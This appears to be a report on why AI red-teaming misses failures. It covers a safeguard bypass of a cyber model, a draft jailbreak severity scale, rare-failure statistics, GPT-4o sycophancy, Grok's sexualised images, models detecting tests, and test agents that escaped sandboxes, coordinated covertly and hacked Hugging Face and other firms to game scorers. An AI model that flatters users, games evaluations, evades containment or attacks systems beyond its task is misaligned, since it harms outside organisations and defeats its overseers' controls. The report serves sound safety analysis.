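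This is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used known flaws and planted ones, which may have been easy to find. Anthropic's tests show that Mythos 5 finds flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, at least when it isn't blocked. If "fix this code" also gets Fable 5 to repair hard-to-find flaws that nobody knew about, an attacker could learn of them from the patches. A direct test would give Fable 5 and the weaker models the same unfamiliar code, containing hard-to-find flaws, and compare what each one fixes. No such comparison appears to be public.

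Fable 5's strong safeguards made it harder for anyone without access to Mythos 5 to check what a jailbreak might release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Moussouris sided with Anthropic on the substance. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that does this has not been bypassed. She has designed vulnerability disclosure programmes for Microsoft and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

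Her argument also has a gap. Kahn points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process. He adds that the method, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, which is to chain several vulnerabilities into an attack without human help. A request can be ordinary defensive work and still help an attacker, and the dispute is over how much it helps.

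Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and Chinese models could review code in a similar way. The signatories know what such models can do in practice, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 34% at turning flaws into attacks. It is more plausible for the narrower skill of spotting known flaws, which is what Amazon tested.

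The dispute was partly political. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours more scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives. He called for a statutory process for testing and approving frontier models. Anthropic also wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every developer.

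Several of the most important facts have only one source. Anthropic is the only source for the tests of weaker models and for the conclusion that no reported jailbreak had gone beyond minor findings. The claim that Amazon's report revealed a national security threat comes from anonymous officials. The description of the method is better supported, since Moussouris and Anthropic largely agree on it and Amazon has not publicly disputed it. On this evidence, the recall looks out of proportion to what Amazon demonstrated. That assessment would change if the technique worked on hard, unknown flaws, or if the government had undisclosed evidence.

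### The repair and its cost

As incident response, the shutdown was the broadest form of containment, and the government chose it over Anthropic's objections. It also sorted users by nationality, which had little to do with who might misuse the model. Anthropic's eventual fix was much narrower, a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5 requests that the classifier blocks are now sent to Opus 4.8.

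The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, though to far fewer people. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company does not say how many attempts it tested, and the figure covers only "the specific technique", so it is weak evidence about variations. A persistent attacker could still get some requests through. Whether this matters depends on how useful the responses are, and nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed that they lack the detail an attacker would need.

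Anthropic also reports that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department had imposed controls on a model whose original safeguards its own testing centre rated highly.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't said how many more. At launch, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards, and even then some security researchers complained that innocuous tasks set them off. One of the researchers, Matt Suiche, said that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough.

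Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic did block the technique, but her second prediction was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and now get a weaker model for ordinary defensive work, while attackers can switch to foreign or open-weight models. Secure coding and debugging are on Anthropic's own list of uses that the classifiers are not meant to block, so the company accepted more errors by its own standard to close a gap that it considered minor.

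Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. But Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5, and that the reason for the change is unclear. This is a loss for red-teaming, since AISI had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards.

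### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Scoring systems existed, such as the one in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which rates jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. But developers and governments had not agreed on any of them, and Anthropic began drafting another with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

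The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
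| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

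The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill in using language models.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They can raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a jailbreak with no foreseeable fix, and a combination with other known weaknesses.

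Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a logging component that a huge number of programs used. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the assessors would have gone on to the other three axes. If the technique found nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the assessors could still have raised the final level because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

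Now suppose a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every scanner can detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing as before. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because it applies within one assessment and a later assessment starts from a new baseline.

### Where the scale is weak

Amazon's bypass is hard to score on the scale. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and complete, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. If the technique can also expose flaws that only Mythos-class models find, it would score well above zero for capability gain and probably high on most of the other axes, because it might work on any code and newspapers have printed its three-word prompt. The manual steps would somewhat lower its score for ease of weaponization. The same bypass could therefore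 score at the bottom of the scale or near the top, depending on the question that the two sides already disagreed about. The scale does at least identify that question, which the government's letter did not.

A score of zero is also hard to establish from examples, because a researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak responsibly will often choose flaws that are already public, which weaker tools can also find. It would be safer for assessors to score capability gain on hard tasks they choose themselves, and to treat a jailbreak as unscored until someone has run those tasks.

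Log4Shell's score falls because the flaw is now public and defenders can scan for it, which makes the moving baseline look more reassuring than it is. The baseline also moves when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Every jailbreak that exposes the same ability could then fall to CJS-0, even though the flaws remain unpatched and attackers are better off than before. That score would correctly reflect how much difference each jailbreak makes, but it would be a poor guide to how much danger there is. If every developer used the others' models as its baseline, each could rate its own jailbreaks as harmless.

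Adding up the scores also causes problems. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four axes, even though the first might give one expert team a devastating attack and the second might give many people a little help. Assessors can raise the first jailbreak's level, but the level then depends on their judgement rather than the arithmetic. The top score for capability gain is also for help useful to experts, whereas most of the company frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed focus on the threat from people with little training.

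The draft also does not settle who does the scoring. In June the developer ran its own comparison and found no uplift, but officials didn't accept the result. A score would have made that disagreement clearer, but it would have had no more authority than the tests behind it. An outside assessor with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have given the score some authority.

Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Its system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, links to the same page. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write the scale, but that doesn't commit them to scoring their own jailbreaks with it or require the government to wait for a score before ordering another model withdrawn.

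## Why do failures reach users after red-teaming?

An escaped flaw can have any of six causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- The threat model left the harm out, so nobody looked for it.
- Testers attacked the model but not the product around it.
- The behaviour was too rare to appear in the test.
- The developer changed the system after the test.
- The model recognised the test and behaved differently.
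- Testers noticed the flaw, and the developer released the system anyway.

One incident can have several of these causes. Some incidents are hard to classify. For example, people still disagree about whether the safeguards were supposed to stop the Fable 5 bypass.

### What a clean test allows at scale

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures. Setting the chance of such a clean result to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

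(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

When a large number n of independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the number of failures. A test of 10,000 trials with no failures can't rule out a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero. Doubling the test to 20,000 trials only halves this upper bound. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure, as many as the service's traffic over three days.

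The grader matters too. If it catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 60,000 a day.

The upper bound is valid only if the testers drew their prompts at random from real use, which they almost never do. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are with people in a personal crisis, that the test contains no such conversations, and that the model handles 10% of them badly. The service then has 100,000 failures a day, more than three times the upper bound, and the test still finds no failures. Running another million trials from the same set of prompts would make the calculated bound much lower without changing the number of people harmed.

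Repeating prompts also makes testing look more thorough than it is. Testers who run 100 prompts 100 times each have 10,000 trials but have tested only 100 situations. They know a lot about those prompts, but up to 3% of other prompts could still cause failures.

Red-team results are biased towards high failure rates, because the prompts are much more hostile than ordinary ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and adversarial prompts can be narrow and unrepresentative. A 5% failure rate on attacks is therefore very weak evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that finding one failure does not tell us how probable it is.

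### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even when a model passes a test of 1,000 prompts, some of those prompts may have come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to that prompt. A 1% chance is a warning sign, even though the prompt will usually pass a single try.

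They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a prompt scoring that high is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives some reason to expect a straight line. They extend the line to forecast results for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

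Here is how that works with invented numbers, where each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5 to the score:

| How rare the prompt is | Score | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and probably saw no harmful reply would learn that a set of 100,000 prompts is likely to include one that produces a harmful reply about one time in five.

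Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used small sets of prompts to forecast the worst result in much larger sets. The prompts asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the experiments forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

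These are good results for such a small sample, but they have two major limitations, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas 100 million uses is 10,000 times larger than a test of 10,000 trials. The test prompts also came from the same source as the deployment prompts, so the experiments did not include users who do something new.

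The second reservation turned out to matter. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the same kind of forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. They measured failure crudely, as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, but it's hard to see why that alone would make every forecast too low.

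Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to rare kinds of prompt that occur in real traffic but that a small test misses entirely. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast line then described the ordinary prompts quite well but missed the attacks. A more sophisticated line would not help if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. They therefore propose training the model itself so that its risks follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

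In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how much computation it takes to measure the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of them.

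Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is impractical, so researchers have used a shortcut called importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that readily gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the original is 1,000 times less likely to write a given answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

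Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer, which is their most worrying result for anyone who relies on a fixed set of test prompts. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A prompt that almost always passes a test can therefore have a close paraphrase that fails about one time in five. The researchers also accurately forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, but those prompts were paraphrases of the same 309 questions, so the test could hardly include the unfamiliar kinds of prompt that made the forecasts on toxic traffic fail.

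### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Rarity does not explain every failure that reaches users. Over two days in April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

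OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers were less sure, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

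OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague warning. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

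During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests look at the same ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and testing. A bigger user trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured those ratings more precisely.

The threat model was also too narrow. The safety evaluations that could block a release tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, but here the user was the person at risk and had asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI red-teamed frontier models and risky new products, but its account doesn't mention red-teaming this update, which the company had expected to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward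 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out fine, though OpenAI doesn't say how often. A developer that stopped every release over such a feeling would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and written a few hundred prompts to check for it, without cancelling the update. Those prompts would probably have revealed the fault, since users noticed it within a weekend.

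### Grok's images of real people

The causes are harder to establish for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can also use through an account on his social network, X. Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reported on 5 January that Britain had asked X how Grok could produce undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample.

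That figure has limits, because many pictures of people in minimal attire are legal and posts that mention Grok are not a random sample of what people do with it. Still, the behaviour was so common that testers would very likely have found it if they had asked for such images at all.

The harm was foreseeable. The UK's Online Safety Act treats child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent as priority illegal content, and it requires X to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). X and xAI should therefore have considered these harms before letting people edit photographs of strangers, though this doesn't prove that anyone there expected what happened.

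The public statements cited here do not establish what xAI tested, though it may have run tests that they don't describe. Ofcom (2026), the UK regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January that covers whether X carried out the required risk assessments. Three days later it was still trying to "get answers into what went wrong". The Grok account posted a reply citing lapses in safeguards, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of what its developer tested or knew. The cause of the failure depends on what was tested. If nobody tried editing photographs of real people, the threat model failed, and if testers tried it and reported the results, the failure was in the decision to release.

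X's attempt to fix Grok shows why testers need to cover the whole product. Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, quotes X's announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. A red team that tested only the public account would have missed failures in the Assistant.

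### Models that recognise a test

Testers can look for the right harm and still miss it if the model behaves better during tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

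Even if a model can spot a test when asked, it may not consider the question unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such signs in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% of real conversations. These figures don't show how often this belief changed the model's behavior. But Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

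Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised gives testers little reason to expect the same in use. Bad results remain more informative, because a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved, even if it thought the situation harmless.

### Testing on replayed conversations

One remedy is to test new models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

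One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of its own simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones, so replaying conversations seems to work quite well at keeping the model from recognising a test.

The forecasts were good in some respects. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve.

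The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones tend to stay rare. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and was no better overall. It did better in the categories where something had changed, which are where a developer most needs a warning, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

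The worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same as in real use, so any large gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the software around the model. Those gaps explained most of the biggest errors, and without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is strong evidence that testing a model outside its product can give wrong results even when the prompts match real use.

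Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers say an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They reached that conclusion afterwards, and for one fairly common behaviour, so it is only modest evidence that the method finds unexpected misbehaviour. The study set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. At 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 3,000 times a day.

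Misbehaviour rates also change after release. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between models. OpenAI adjusted its standing instructions and other settings during deployment, which may explain some of the variation. Either way, a test result from launch day goes out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model's weights.

Replay is harder for agents, because an unreleased model acting on real files and networks could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues gave a second model the original session and a copy of the code, and had it simulate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones and picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Outsiders can try the method with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, but those forecasts were off by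 a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data.

Replaying past conversations can't test a model against jailbreaks that appear later or requests that people will make only once a new feature exists, and better engineering won't change this. For example, replaying old chats with a text-only bot would not have revealed problems with an image editor.

### What more red-teaming would fix

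Extra red-teaming helps most when testers have attacked the model but not the product. They can use their existing methods to try every way into the product, with its real tools and settings.

Extra red-teaming effort can help when a threat model left something out, but only if it involves different people or covers different harms. Given another month, the same specialists would mostly search the same places. GPT-4o's testers came close to finding the problem in a few sessions, and a red team that had asked how the model might harm a user with no bad intentions could well have identified it.

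A red team is better than random testing at finding rare failures because it can focus on the prompts most likely to cause them, and repeated attempts catch failures that a single try would miss. It can find a one-in-a-million failure without running millions of trials, but it can't tell how often that failure will happen in ordinary use. Some failures will appear first in live traffic, however long the red team works.

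If the system changes after the test, frequent testing matters more than thorough testing. One day of testing the new version may reveal more about it than two months of testing the previous one. If the model recognises tests, running more of the same kind will only produce the same reassuring results. More realistic tests would help, including replaying past conversations to test everyday behaviour.

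More red-teaming cannot fix a decision to release a system despite a known flaw. OpenAI's testers had already said that something was off. A second team saying so might have changed the decision, but only if somebody had been willing to weigh the testers' concerns against the approval of the users in the trial. If it turns out that testers at xAI had reported the images of undressed people before release, hiring more testers would not have prevented the failure.

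## What happens when a test itself causes the incident?

A capability evaluation can harm people who never use the model. Evaluators remove the safeguards to see the most the model can do, give it tools and plenty of time, and, in a cybersecurity test, tell it to break into a system. The sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and the network controls around it may then be the only barrier between the model and a real company's computers. In 2026, this containment failed during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

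### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents being tested also ran without the product's standing instructions and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Most of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol.

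The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server that OpenAI had set up for the purpose. They found ways to leave each other messages on this server, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to take control of parts of its production systems and copy four private code repositories.

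OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that the rest could learn from the result.

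### The warnings and the discovery

The problem had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes on the software server. By 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

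On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Hugging Face discovered the attack. The company contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm, about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, led its staff to files that the agents had stored with a third company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When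 OpenAI warned Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, about an attack it already knows. An alarm would also not have been enough, because the one on 27 June worked and people still let the run continue.

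### What the agents were after

Both reports conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI says the agents were looking there for solutions to their tasks, and treats this as reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. But METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

METR's reading fits the order of events better. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of hidden text that proves a break-in. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would search their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face would hold records of other ExploitGym runs with clues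 about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

This interpretation is tentative. METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. Still, which interpretation is right matters for prevention. Keeping answers off the internet could solve much of the problem if the agents had only been looking for answers, but it would have changed little if they were trying to beat a scorer.

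The two reports agree that impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet this group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the internal model had learned some of its habits in training, where it was rewarded for exploiting its environment. METR could not check this because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover training, safeguards or the company's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI alone, although a company has little reason to invent one that makes it look this bad.

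### Breaches during tests of Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six runs going back to April. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, a security company that several AI developers hire. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so no model had to escape its test environment to get online. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions.

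Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them all.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

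At first Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described them as both, and said that the models had shown motivated reasoning and recklessness. The later description is more convincing, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it kept attacking once it knew the company was real.

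Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another test that Irregular ran, according to Willison (2026). An OpenAI model was also involved in an Irregular incident, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

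Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company "unintentionally" made internet access available. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes its statement that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That distinction is fair but hardly a defence, because an open connection is much easier to prevent than an attack through an unknown flaw. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts said the company's account left key questions unanswered. The account omitted the number of incidents. Four competing developers had relied on Irregular, so a single bad setting could have affected all of them, and outsiders still can't tell whether there was one mistake or several.

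### What kind of incident is this?

By the OECD's definitions, these were incidents and not just hazards, because the models got into other organisations' systems. But no customer had abused a product, so trust and safety staff had no account to ban. The failures also happened in test configurations that were not for sale, so they were not escaped flaws in the usual sense.

Red-teaming the released product would not have exposed the weakness either. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its public models reduced attacks on systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. A red team could have tested the product for months without touching the software server that the agents broke through.

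ComplexDiscovery argues that people should not confuse a sandbox escape with a model that goes beyond its task. The two call for different remedies. Its example of a model going beyond its task comes from a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the worst episode, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to influence real software maintainers. AISI found no resulting harm.

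| Case | How the models reached outsiders | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | They exploited an unknown flaw in a server inside the test environment | More than one barrier, and stopping the run after the June alarm |
| Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini in Irregular's tests | A misconfiguration left an internet connection open | Checking the connection before each test |
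| Claude and OpenAI models in AISI's test | AISI had allowed internet access | Clear limits on what to touch, and someone able to stop a run |

### Who should have red-teamed the test environment?

Before a developer hands over a model for testing, the operator of the test environment should attack that environment and show the developer the results. The operator knows the network, but only the developer has much idea of how capable the new model is. When OpenAI tests its own models on its own servers, it has to both attack the environment and review the results.

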